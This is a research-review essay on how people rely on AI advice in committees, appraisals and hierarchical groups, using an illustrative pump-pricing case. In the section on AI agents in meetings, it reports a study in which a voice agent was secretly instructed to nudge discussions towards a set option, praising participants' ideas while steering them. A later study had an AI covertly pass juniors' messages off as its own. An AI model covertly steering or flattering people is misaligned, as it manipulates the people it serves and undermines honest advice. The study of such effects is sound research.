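An organisation can easily change when people see the AI's answer. Suppose three committee members would privately estimate £90,000, £100,000 and £110,000 for a pump, and the AI estimates £150,000. The committee could proceed in three ways.

- If members write down their estimates first, the committee has four separate figures. Giving each the same weight produces £112,500.
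- If members see the AI's figure first and each moves 40% of the way towards it, they arrive with £114,000, £120,000 and £126,000. These look like three people who roughly agree. If the committee now averages them with the AI's £150,000, it gets £127,500. The AI's figure has a weight of 55% instead of 25%, because it has entered the calculation twice.
- If members discuss the pump before they see the AI's figure, they may settle on £100,000 together. They then have a joint position to defend, and may dismiss the £150,000 even if the tool knows about a price rise that they have missed.

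None of these orders is best in every case. If the AI is much more accurate than the members, £127,500 may be closer to the final bill than £112,500. But writing estimates down first lets the committee see how far the AI's estimate differs from its members' and decide how much weight it deserves.

Natali and colleagues compared showing groups the AI's answer before and after they had begun their discussion. After members answered individually, some groups saw the AI's answer and then had two minutes to discuss it. Others discussed the puzzle for a minute, gave a group answer, saw the AI's answer and then had one more minute. The groups that saw the AI's answer first went from 58% to 79% correct, and those that talked first went from 50% to 75%. In the groups that talked first, the discussion alone reduced the number of errors from 38 to 32, and the AI's answer and the extra minute reduced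 it to 19. These groups gave up fewer correct answers for the AI's wrong ones, but more often kept a wrong answer when the AI was right.

Natali and colleagues suspect that talking first led to groupthink, in which members value agreement over criticism, and left the AI's advice with little influence. But these groups also had only half as long to consider the advice, and they started from a lower score. The experiment was also very small, with three or four groups at most using each order. The paper reports six groups in total, although its test statistics imply seven.

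Individuals can find it hard to give up their first answer. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, describes six studies by Kyootai Lee and colleagues in which people estimated companies' credit ratings, received an AI's advice and could then revise their estimates. Over 30 rounds, most people settled between the AI's figure and their own, but closer to their own. Those who moved further towards the AI's figure made smaller errors, so people were giving its advice too little weight. They underweighted advice from humans slightly more.

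People also learned from feedback. Over three sessions, their first estimates became more accurate and moved closer to the AI's. This is a drawback for an organisation that uses first estimates to check the AI. An analyst who has learned to predict the tool's answer will probably start to make its mistakes too, so her estimate will no longer expose them, even if she writes it down before opening the software.

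Lee and colleagues then added a second anchor, the company's credit score from the previous year. People were much more likely to follow the AI when its recommendation was close to that score, and they relied on their own judgment when the two conflicted. But a credit-rating tool may well use last year's score as an input, in which case some agreement is inevitable and is only weak evidence that the recommendation is right.

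People may therefore give the AI too much weight if they see its answer first, and too little if they answer first themselves. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) proposes a laboratory experiment to test the effect of order more cleanly, using repeated forecasts in a task modelled on aviation. The experiment would vary whether the person or the AI goes first and, separately, whether participants are warned about the AI's accuracy. This would help separate the effect of seeing a figure early from the effect of believing it is reliable. The research is still in progress, and the paper gives no results.

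### AI agents that take part in meetings

An AI that can speak may join a discussion at any point, so the order is no longer fixed in advance. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, studied 18 pairs of friends, partners or colleagues. Each pair played consultants advising a school and held three discussions on a video call with a voice agent called Lisa. In one, they had to decide which facilities a school on Mars should prioritise. The experimenters had instructed the agent to nudge each discussion towards a particular option, and did not tell the participants.

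Each pair tried three arrangements. In the first, the agent had a place at the virtual table and could speak at any time. In the second, it stayed at the edge of the screen until someone invited it in. In the third, it was absent from the shared call, but each person could consult it in a private room.

When the agent was at the table, pairs examined its suggestions together, and one person's objection often encouraged the other to object too. But they were also polite to it, as they would be to a colleague. They invited it to speak during lulls and asked for its opinion even after they had agreed with each other, which gave it more chances to influence them. Some admitted that they criticised it less than they would have in private, because their partner was watching. Most pairs who could send the agent back to the edge left it at the table after inviting it in.

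In the private rooms, people rarely argued with the agent. They asked it specific questions, and it typically praised their ideas while bringing in its assigned theme. One pair had agreed to build a school programme around cultural experiences, but after consulting the agent separately, they came back talking mainly about trade. Others used the private rooms to collect arguments against their partner, and reported only the parts of the agent's answers that supported their side.

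Participants' ratings of the agent's influence on the final decision did not differly significantly between the arrangements. But ratings cannot capture influence that people fail to notice, and the tasks had no correct answers, so the experiment doesn't measure overreliance. Its private rooms still resemble a common situation at work, where each member of a committee consults a chatbot before the meeting. The others then hear the chatbot's suggestion as a colleague's opinion and don't know to treat it as AI advice.

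### Panels of several AIs

A company might try to guard against one tool's errors by consulting several. Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment compared panels of one, three and five models. Each participant made 50 predictions about strangers' incomes, reoffending or interest in a second date. They answered, saw each model's prediction with a short explanation, and answered again. Final answers were more accurate with three models than with one on income (73.7% correct against 70.6%) and dating (medians of 68% and 64%), but there was no significant difference on reoffending. Final answers with five models were not significantly better than with one on any task.

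A dissenting model reduced overreliance, but it also made people less willing to follow a majority that was right, which led to some underreliance. In panels of three, participants who started with the right answer on the income task kept it only 21% of the time when all three models were wrong, but 60% of the time when one model disagreed with the wrong majority. The results for the other two tasks were similar. Participants who started with a wrong answer on income switched to the right one 90% of the time when all three models were right, and 46% of the time when only two were. Across all the cases where participants first disagreed with the majority, their final answers were no more accurate with a dissenter than without one.

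In panels of five, a single dissenter reduced how often people switched answers from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. However, how often people kept a correct answer against a wrong majority did not change significantly on any task. When the panel split three to two, the advice no longer improved accuracy, and people became less confident on two of the three tasks.

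In these comparisons, Tsuchiya and Baba did not decide at random when the models would agree. Models probably agree more often on easy cases, so some of the differences may come from the cases themselves. An organisation could also introduce dissent on purpose. Chiang, Lu and colleagues propose using a language model to do this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*.

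A unanimous answer from a panel of AI models is stronger evidence if the models make their errors independently. If three models are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong in 2.7%, so a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time. With five such models, a unanimous answer is right 99% of the time. If the models are copies of each other, they always agree, and their answer is right 70% of the time however many there are.

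Real models usually fall somewhere in between. If the models rely on the same clue in half of all cases, they give the same answer in those cases, and it might be right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent in the other half, a unanimous answer from three models is right 76% of the time, and one from five models only 74%. The larger panel's agreement is slightly less reliable because five models with independent errors seldom all agree, so a unanimous answer is more likely to come from the shared clue.

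A similar limit applies to numerical estimates. If n equally accurate, unbiased models have errors with a correlation of r between each pair, averaging them is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is worth more than two.

The models in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment were decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of simple questions about the case. The trees for each task came from one "random forest", a method that builds each tree from a random selection of the data and features so that the trees differ. The experimenters kept only trees that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 test cases. Participants saw the trees as separate advisers, each with its own explanation, but one language model had written all the explanations. Because the trees shared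 training cases, an unusual pattern in those cases could have caused errors in several trees at once.

The water company would have the same difficulty if it asked three chatbots to price a pump. The chatbots may have learned from the same published price lists or be built on the same model. Tsuchiya and Baba also warn that anyone can copy AIs cheaply to create an "artificial majority". A committee can create one by accident if several members bring the same tool's figure, so it needs to ask where the figures came from before counting how many members agree.

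## Managers who judge employees for overriding the AI

In most of the group experiments, nobody had power over anybody else's pay, but the water company's manager reviews the analyst's performance and can see when she overrides the tool. If she replaces the tool's £150,000 with £110,000, he may credit her with good judgment or think she is ignoring software that the company paid for. Her guess about his reaction can change what she files, regardless of what she believes about the pump.

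### Lower bonuses for justified overrides

Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, of the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin, ran a laboratory experiment on how managers judge employees who override a model's recommendations. A model recommended a decision, which a decision-maker either followed or overrode. A manager then set the decision-maker's bonus. In different versions of the experiment, managers could see all of the recommendations, only one or none.

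According to the ResponseSource press release *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice*, managers paid lower bonuses to people who overrode the AI, even when those people's own knowledge had led to a better decision and outcome. Decision-makers who feared this penalty followed the AI against their better judgment, and the quality of decisions fell.

The release leaves out the number of participants, the payoffs, the size of the penalty and how often people followed bad recommendations. Short articles such as Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) omit these details too. The finding is therefore a reason to take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how large the problem is. A CV that de Véricourt compiled around 2024 lists "Delegated decisions and blame to Humans and Machines" as work in progress, which is probably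 this project.

Comparing the versions of the experiment could show what managers were reacting to. A manager who can't see the recommendation doesn't know whether the employee overrode it, so if he pays just as little for the same decision and result, he must dislike something else about them. If he pays less only when he can see the recommendation, he is penalising the override itself. The press release does not give the bonuses for each version.

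It is also unclear what the managers counted as a good decision. According to BlueSky Thinking's *Workers Are Punished For Overriding AI Decisions*, an article from the same public-relations agency, they evaluated outcomes. But a decision with the better chance of success can still turn out badly, and a manager who looks only at results will sometimes punish an employee for making it. This would be unfair, but it would not show that the manager prefers the AI.

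### Who gets the blame

People often blame others for bad luck. In an experiment in *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013), one participant chose between a lottery and a safe asset for another participant. The recipient got the payment, then divided a sum of money between the chooser and a third person. Recipients blamed choosers for the lottery's result, which choosers could not control, whichever option they had picked. Someone who had chosen the safe asset could therefore receive less money because the lottery would have paid well.

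This suggests why an employee may suffer more for a wrong override than for a wrong acceptance. If the analyst overrides the tool and is wrong, the tool's figure is on file, and her manager can see what the company would have had if she had accepted it. If she accepts the tool's figure and it is wrong, nobody can see that she privately thought £110,000, so her manager has no better alternative to compare with her decision, and he can blame the software.

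In a hypothetical example, the analyst's bonus for an estimate depends on whether she accepted the AI's figure and whether her choice was right. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that exactly one figure, hers or the AI's, is right.

| | Choice turns out right | Choice turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the AI's figure | £100 | £80 |
| She overrides it | £90 | £30 |

Suppose she is 80% sure the AI is wrong. If she accepts its figure, her expected bonus is £84, because she gets £100 in the 20% of cases where the AI is right and £80 in the rest. If she overrides it, her expected bonus is only £78. A self-interested analyst therefore accepts a figure she believes is wrong, and the company gets the right figure 20% of the time instead of 80%.

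More generally, let b be the amount she loses for a wrong override, s the amount she loses for a wrong acceptance, and c the amount she loses for a justified override. As long as s is larger than c, overriding pays when her confidence in her own figure is greater than

b / (b + s − c)

With losses of £70, £20 and £10, she has to be more than 87.5% sure. If the manager stopped penalising justified overrides, the threshold would fall to 78%. If he kept that penalty but treated both kinds of error equally harshly, it would fall to 54%. In this example, most of the distortion comes from his leniency towards errors he can blame on the tool, although the headlines were about the penalty for justified overrides.

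If that penalty rose from £10 to £20, a justified override would cost her as much as a wrong acceptance, and she could never gain by overriding, even if she were certain the AI was wrong.

The evidence is mixed on whether people blame each other less for a machine's errors. In the laboratory experiment *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), participants solved logic puzzles that affected their own pay and other people's. They could let their own performance count or rely on an agent, which was either another participant or an algorithm. Other participants could then reward or punish them. The results suggest that people escape blame more easily when they delegate to a machine than to a person.

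Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy found no such pattern in two survey experiments with three representative samples of Americans. Respondents assessed a judge who had agreed or disagreed with an algorithm, and neither choice shifted blame as expected. The respondents were members of the public reacting to a stranger in a written scenario. A manager who has pushed for a tool, or has to explain a loss to his boss, may react differently, but that remains to be shown.

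Bail judges seem more willing to make lenient decisions when a recommendation supports them. These decisions determine whether, and on what terms, a defendant stays free before trial. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to the recommendation itself rather than the algorithm's prediction, so new information about the defendant is a less likely explanation. A judge may find it easier to release a defendant if she can point to the recommendation should the defendant commit a crime. She may also take the recommendation as guidance on what the court system wants.

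### Following labels that are obviously wrong

An employee may feel uneasy about contradicting a tool even before a manager reacts. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, tested this in four studies where 1,445 crowd-workers classified images and an AI sometimes recommended the wrong label. The set-up drew on conformity research like Deutsch and Gerard's line-judging experiment. A substantial share of the workers followed the wrong labels, although they could do the task perfectly without help.

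The easy task helps separate normative pressure from trust in the AI's accuracy. A layperson who accepts a wrong label for an X-ray may believe that the AI can detect something she can't, but she has much less reason to believe this about a picture she can classify without error. Liel and Zalmanson also measured people's discomfort with disagreeing with the AI, which statistically accounted for part of the overreliance.

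That does not prove discomfort caused it. Briefly doubting what they saw may have made some people both feel uncomfortable and follow the AI. Others may have accepted labels without looking closely, to save effort. Discomfort accounted for only part of the effect, so the results are consistent with both explanations.

Liel and Zalmanson attribute the pressure to the legitimacy of algorithms in social and working life. Their explanation qualifies the earlier evidence that AI influences people mainly through information. A crowd-worker normally receives the AI's labels from the client who pays for the task, so disagreeing with the AI may feel like disagreeing with the client. If so, some of the pressure comes from the employer even when no manager is present.

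People conformed less when they thought their decisions had large real-life effects. A nurse who can see the patient may therefore be more likely to resist a wrong recommendation than an analyst who files forty estimates a week and never sees a pump.

### Employees who avoid relying on AI

Being watched can also make people use AI too little. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". They earned $10, and 30% would get an offer of a second job at double the pay. Higher scores from a human-resources (HR) specialist improved their chances of getting the offer.

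Workers chose a category for each image, then saw the recommendation of an AI they knew was 85% accurate. If the recommendation differed from their choice, they could switch to it or keep their own answer. Almog told some workers that the HR specialist would see only their final accuracy, and others that the specialist would also see how often they had switched.

When their reliance was visible, workers switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Over 50 images, that is about two fewer switches and one or two more errors. They spent about two seconds longer on their first choices, but these were no more accurate, and they did not get better at deciding when to switch. The workers knew that the specialist had been told to score them on how accurate they would be in another round of the same AI-assisted task. In an ordinary office, where the criteria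 are less clear, the effect could be larger.

To reassure some workers, Almog also told them that the specialist knew about their strong record on the platform, but this did not reduce the effect. After the task, workers chose whether their public feedback should praise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. Those who expected the feedback to reveal whether they had used the AI more than average chose confidence more than twice as often as other workers.

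The workers' fears had some basis. When Almog rehired some of them to score each other's records, they penalised three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer, even though part of their own pay depended on how accurate their assigned partner would be. These evaluators were fellow freelancers, but Almog cites similar attitudes in other workplaces. In a study by Yang and colleagues, physicians thought less of the clinical skills of colleagues who relied on generative AI, and Reif, Larrick and Soll found that people who use AI face penalties at work.

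Almog's model of this behaviour also fits the opposite pressure in the experiment by Kremer and colleagues. A worker whose first answer differs from the AI's switches if

p < κ − λ

Here p is her confidence in her own answer, κ is the probability that the AI is right, and λ is the penalty she expects for relying on it, in units of accuracy. With κ at 85% and a penalty of 10 percentage points, a worker who is 80% sure keeps her answer, although the AI is more likely to be right. If her manager rewards reliance instead, λ is negative. At −10 points, she gives up an answer she is 90% sure of. Accuracy is highest when λ is zero, so both kinds of manager get worse decisions.

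The penalty may not fully explain why visibility reduced accuracy so much. If both of Almog's percentages refer to all images, workers lost about 0.6 correct answers for every switch they gave up. In the model, a worker gives up a switch only when it would raise her chance of being right by less than λ. So either workers expected a very large penalty, or they overrated their first answers and underestimated how much switching would help.

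Another reason to override is to look skilled. Suppose half of the company's analysts can improve on the tool in one case in five, and the other half never can. If everyone acted in the company's interest, only skilled analysts would override. A manager who saw an override would then know the analyst was skilled. After seeing a single acceptance, the manager would put the chance that the analyst was skilled at only 44%.

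Unskilled analysts would then have a strong incentive to override the tool too, even when they expected it to be right, because overriding would make them look skilled. This makes the arrangement that is best for the company unstable. The incentive is weaker if the manager soon finds out which overrides were right, but the final bill for a pump may take a year to arrive.

### When a penalty for overriding makes sense

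The press release on the Kremer experiment recommends encouraging employees to depart from the AI whenever they disagree with it. This would be bad advice for many decision-makers. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

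Such comparisons are difficult because a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues developed methods to deal with these missing outcomes. The methods are quasi-experimental, meaning they use variation that arises without a planned experiment.

If the water company's analysts were like these judges, getting most of them to stop overriding the tool would improve its budgets. But penalizing all analysts alike for overriding would also deter the few whose overrides help, so the company would do better to identify those few. Doing so takes a long record of each analyst's overrides. Suppose 10 of 100 analysts are right in 60% of their overrides and the other 90 are right in 40%. After 20 overrides each, about 8 of the good overriders and 11 of the poor ones will have been right more than half the time, so a manager who trusted everyone with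 such a record would trust more poor overriders than good ones. After 100 overrides each, nearly all of the good ones would pass the same test, but only one or two of the poor ones would.

The judges' results also depend on the algorithm. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial of a pretrial risk tool. The tool's recommendations did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the tool would have made the decisions less accurate, so there would have been little reason to penalise judges for overriding it.

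*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes frequent overrides in several studies. In one, judges who received recommendations followed them 70% of the time. The review also describes a laboratory study by Green and Chen in which people with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. Those with advice would have been more accurate if they had followed it more often.

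The business-school publication IESE Insight describes a similar problem at the clothing chain Zara. Zara introduced a system that recommended prices for clearance sales and let managers override it. In a pilot, managers who followed the recommendations increased clearance revenue by almost 6%. After Zara introduced the system worldwide, managers began to ignore it, sometimes more than half the time, and cut prices when it recommended leaving them unchanged. Revenue was lower for managers who overrode the system more often.

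Some of this difference may come from the shops, since a manager with unpopular stock might both cut prices more and earn less. But the managers were also used to weekly reports on their inventory levels. A manager who looks at unsold stock every week may care more about clearing it than about the revenue it brings in, and so have a reason to override a system designed to raise revenue. Changing those reports might reduce these overrides more than penalizing them would.

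A company can also decide in advance which cases need a person. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people respond too little to AI predictions, mainly because they are overconfident about their own information. The best policy in their analysis automates the cases where the AI is confident and gives the uncertain ones to people, who can also see the AI's prediction. Most of the benefit comes from automating the confident cases, and showing people the AI's predictions adds almost nothing. Under this policy, a company has less reason to penalise overrides, because employees no longer handle the cases where overriding the AI is most likely to do harm.

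### What employees have to answer for

Whether accountability makes people check more carefully depends on what they are accountable for. In an experiment on simulated flights published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias when participants were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Being accountable to her manager may not have this benefit for the analyst if she already knows that he wants her to agree with the tool. She can satisfy him by agreeing, and checking further only risks finding something she would have to tell him.

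Telling managers to judge accuracy may not be enough, because Almog's workers changed their behaviour despite such an instruction. It may be safer to leave reliance on the AI out of appraisals. A manager who sees only how close an analyst's figures came to the final bills cannot reward or penalise her for agreeing with the tool. In Almog's experiment, workers whose evaluator saw only accuracy made better use of the AI.

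The company still needs to know which employees override the AI well. It could have someone other than the manager analyse the overrides and release the results only after enough cases to tell skill from luck. It would also have to examine accepted recommendations. If it investigates only overrides, wrong acceptances are much less likely to be discovered, so employees have a reason to accept even if the official penalty is the same for a wrong acceptance as for a wrong override.

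Recording the analyst's own estimate before she sees the tool's would make the comparison fairer. Her £110,000 would be on file next to the tool's £150,000. If she wrongly accepted the tool's figure, the manager could see that she had given up a better one, so agreeing with the tool would no longer protect her from blame. But a manager who dislikes disagreement could also use these records to identify doubters, so it matters who can read them. The experiments on shared checking also relied on showing each person's own results, and expecting that feedback kept people working hard.

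It is also unfair to hold employees accountable for accuracy if they can't do anything about an error. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends assigning oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola similarly argues that employees must be able to use their formal right to override in practice. If the analyst needs three signatures to override the tool and none to accept its figure, she will accept some figures that she doubts, even if her manager would never hold an override against her.

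Managers can lose sight of their own responsibility too. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports on a 2026 study of HR and finance managers by Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group. The study, which included a survey and a randomised experiment, found that managers reviewed an AI's work less carefully when they thought of it as a coworker rather than as software.

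In the study's scenario, the AI prepares invoices for approval and recommends whether to pay them, but cannot release a payment without a manager's signature. Calling the AI an employee changes neither the invoice nor the manager's duty to check it. A human analyst can lose her bonus for sending the manager a bad invoice, which gives her a reason to be careful. The AI has no bonus to lose, so the manager has less reason to rely on the AI's recommendation to pay.

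## Junior members who disagree with senior colleagues

An employee who overrides an AI tool on her own may lose part of her bonus. In a meeting, she may also have to contradict people who outrank her. Suppose the water company's investment committee consists of three directors and a junior engineer. The AI tool recommends a £150,000 pump, and the directors want to approve it. Only the engineer has visited the site, and she knows that a £110,000 pump would be big enough. If she says nothing, the committee will overrely on the tool.

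### Why juniors stay silent

The engineer may expect the directors to retaliate, perhaps by giving her a poor appraisal or leaving her out of the next project. If she considers only her own interests, she will speak up when

q × g > c

Here q is the chance that she changes the committee's decision, g is what she gains if she does, and c is what she loses by objecting. The formula leaves out the £40,000 the company would save. If changing the decision is worth £200 to her and objecting would lose her the equivalent of £100, she needs a better than even chance of persuading the directors. Rank can discourage her because directors can make her lose more by objecting and may be less willing to change their minds for a junior colleague.

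If the engineer votes for the £150,000 pump while privately disagreeing, she misleads the directors about how reliable the figure is. Suppose 20% of the tool's recommendations are wrong, and she notices 80% of the errors and never raises a false alarm. If she always spoke up, the directors could be 95% sure of any recommendation she didn't object to. If she mentions only a quarter of the errors she notices, they should be only 83% sure, barely more than the 80% they would have assumed without her. Directors who believe she would have mentioned any error she noticed will be too confident.

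Groups can lose information even when nobody has a higher rank. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member knows something the others don't and the group can find the best option only by combining what they know. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that groups talk more about information everyone has than about information only one person has. This problem gets worse when a junior member is afraid to speak.

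Even when junior members speak up, the group may not accept what they say. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* describes a 1950s experiment with Navy bombing crews. When the pilot knew the correct answer to a problem, 94% of the group accepted it. The figure was 80% when the navigator knew it and 63% when the gunner did. The others may have assumed that higher rank meant more knowledge, or gunners may have argued less forcefully. If a junior member speaks up half the time and the group accepts 63% of what she says, her information influences less than a third of the decisions it should.

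### How leaders respond to challenges

Many employees say they don't speak up to their boss because they fear repercussions. Research by the management scholar Ethan Burris suggests that this fear is realistic, according to *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (University of Texas at Austin, 2009). *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) reports three studies that compare "challenging voice", which aims to change how an organisation does things, with "supportive voice", which defends current practice.

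In a study of 281 restaurants, summarised in the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*, managers gave better ratings to employees who spoke supportively and more often rated those who challenged them as poor performers. This doesn't prove that challenging a manager lowers an employee's rating, since employees who are doing badly may also have more to complain about. In a second study, 45 business students and professionals played managers and read about an employee who was either challenging or supportive. They rated the challenging employee as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less willing to adopt the employee's ideas. These raters knew only what they had read about the employee, so a difference in past performance is a less likely explanation.

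The third study resembles the engineer's situation. In 51 teams of four, undergraduates chose a supply strategy for a bookshop chain's new music department. All the members had facts that favoured one approach, but one member also had facts showing that another was better, and had instructions to speak up. The more this member challenged the group's view, the lower the leader tended to rate their performance and the less valuable the leader found their comments. In some teams, the others believed that this member had special expertise. Leaders valued the comments of these supposed experts more, but frequent challenges damaged their standing with the leader as much as they did for non-experts.

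These leaders had seen only the facts that favoured the other approach, so the challenger probably seemed wrong to them, and they were not necessarily being petty. A director who has seen only the AI's estimate is in the same position. To judge the engineer's objection fairly, he first has to find out what she knows that he doesn't.

A good relationship with the boss may not make disagreeing easier. University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows* reports that employees who felt close to their leaders did not raise more concerns, and leaders were not more receptive to employees they felt close to, contrary to what the researchers expected. Leaders who discourage challenges may also hurt their own results. In North Carolina State University's *Why Do Leaders Like Bootlickers* (2025), the management researcher Bradley Kirkman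 says that voicing challenges makes employees more creative and more willing to share knowledge, which benefits the business.

### The case for hierarchy

Hierarchy seems to make teams perform slightly worse on average. A meta-analysis of 54 studies, covering 13,914 teams, found a correlation of −.08 between hierarchy and team performance. If both are normally distributed, about 47% of the more hierarchical half of teams perform better than the median team, compared with 53% of the less hierarchical half. Hierarchy was also linked to lower viability (r = −.11), which is a team's capacity to keep working together.

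The meta-analysis attributes the harm to conditions that make conflict more likely. Hierarchy was more strongly linked to poor performance in teams whose membership was unstable, whose members had different skills, or whose ranks could change. A junior member who keeps quiet avoids open conflict, so these results do not show how much her silence harms the team. Poor performance may also explain some of the correlation, if organisations impose more hierarchy on teams that are already struggling.

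The meta-analysis did not, in general, support the argument that hierarchy helps teams coordinate because members know who decides and whom to follow. It found no extra benefit for complex tasks or for tasks where members depend on each other, but hierarchy was more helpful when the task was ambiguous. Ambiguous tasks could include judging an AI's estimate when nobody will know the right answer for a year.

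Deferring to seniors can also be sensible. Suppose a director is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, an engineer is right about 60%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the director is right about 73% of the time, so the committee should side with him if it knows nothing else. But the engineer's site visit makes this case an exception, and the committee can't know that unless she mentions the visit.

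A team may be able to keep its formal ranks without rank determining who speaks. *Team hierarchical adaptability* (Abi-Esber, Greer and De Hoogh, 2025) examines teams that repeatedly shift between more equal and more hierarchical patterns of influence from task to task, while their formal ranks stay the same. Its five studies, including field data and a laboratory experiment, support the idea that such teams coordinate and perform better than teams that are always hierarchical or always flat.

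The investment committee could try something similar by giving everyone an equal say while it collects objections to the AI's figure, then letting the most senior director decide. This would make it easier for the engineer to speak, but the director would still have power over her career after the meeting, so she would have to trust him not to punish her for what she said.

### Three seniors, one junior and an AI

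In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) at the South Korean university UNIST tested whether an AI can make it easier for a junior to disagree. They put 48 people into 12 online chat groups and randomly assigned three "seniors" and one "junior" in each. They told seniors they would receive a gift card worth 20,000 won, and juniors that they would receive one worth 15,000. After the discussions, the seniors would evaluate the junior's attitude and contribution and decide whether to award the other 5,000. In the end, everyone received 20,000.

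Each group had 20 minutes to choose an employee to promote to team leader, and another 20 to choose a contractor. Both tasks offered a safe option, an ambitious but unproven one, and a less attractive compromise. The instructions told seniors to protect the organisation's stability and juniors to prove themselves with an ambitious choice. This made disagreement likely without telling anyone what to argue.

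The groups did one task without AI and one with an AI devil's advocate, which argues against the prevailing view to make a group think harder. About every eight messages, the AI summarised the emerging consensus, acknowledged the reasons for it and asked a gentle question that challenged it.

On a seven-point scale, juniors' satisfaction with the decision process rose from 3.92 without the AI to 4.68 with it (p = .003), and their satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.08 to 4.96 (p = .001). Seniors were also more satisfied. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can disagree without being punished or excluded, did not change significantly. Juniors rated it 3.67 without the AI and 4.08 with it, while seniors rated it about 6 both times.

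Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, expanded the experiment to 96 people in 24 groups. Each group again did one task without AI and one with it. In the AI task, half of the groups received AI counterarguments as before. In the other groups, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which the AI rephrased and posted as its own opinion. The AI kept posting its own counterarguments too, so that nobody could tell which messages came from the junior. The seniors did not know the private channel existed.

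| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and anonymous relaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

In the statistical model comparing each person's ratings with and without AI, relaying lowered juniors' psychological safety by 1.40 points (standard error 0.28, p < .001) and made them feel 0.96 points more marginalised (p < .001). Counterarguments alone left their psychological safety unchanged and made them feel 0.53 points less marginalised (p < .05). Juniors' satisfaction with the final decision rose by 1.17 points with counterarguments alone (p < .001) and fell by 0.63 points with relaying (p < .05). Seniors' ratings changed much less.

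The increase in participation is less certain. Juniors in the relaying groups typed more but did not send more messages, and the difference in typing was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. If the typing count includes private messages to the AI, juniors may not have written more to the group.

The two studies probably share participants. Juniors' average safety rating with AI counterarguments is 4.08 in both, with the same standard deviation, and some of the interview quotations are nearly identical. If so, the 2026 study would extend the first rather than independently replicate it, and the evidence would come from 24 groups instead of 36. Juniors in the relaying groups would also have rated their safety at about 4.8 without AI, making the fall to 3.17 steeper than the table suggests. That result still depends on only 12 juniors.

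### Why anonymous relaying backfired

Lee and colleagues had expected anonymity to make junior members feel safer, but they learned in interviews that seniors often ignored the AI. "The fact that it wasn't a person made the AI's words carry less weight," one interviewee said. Seniors rejected nobody's opinion when they ignored the AI's own counterarguments, but when they ignored a message it had relayed for a junior member, she saw them dismiss her idea and could not defend it without revealing that it was hers.

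In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee and Lee (2026) report that juniors lost credit for their ideas, and that the ideas lost influence because they appeared to come from a machine. They describe this as invisibility. They also warn that seniors may argue against an AI's objections to strengthen their own position, and that the organisations that most need such a tool may be the least likely to adopt it.

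The private channel created practical problems too. The AI posted only after every eight messages, so a junior's point could arrive after the discussion had moved on. One junior thought the AI had made their idea sound too formal. Juniors also had to follow the group's discussion while deciding what to tell the AI. Lee and colleagues suggest letting juniors approve the wording of each message and choose when to send it. They also suggest asking groups to respond to each counterargument before voting, which would make objections harder to ignore.

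An ordinary anonymous suggestion box would have a different weakness, because if three directors agree and then receive an anonymous objection, they can easily guess who wrote it. The experiment avoided this by hiding the private channel from the seniors, but a company would struggle to keep such a feature secret for long. Once the directors knew about it, they might take the AI's objections more seriously, or they might suspect the engineer of writing all of them.

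Juniors had little influence over the result with either version of the AI, and about 80% of final decisions matched the seniors' preference. Rank may not be the reason, because someone outnumbered three to one would probably lose most arguments even among equals. The experiment had no groups in which one person faced a majority of the same rank, so it cannot separate the effect of rank from the effect of being outnumbered. Participants were also anonymous strangers with little money at stake, whereas the engineer has to work with the directors again the next day.

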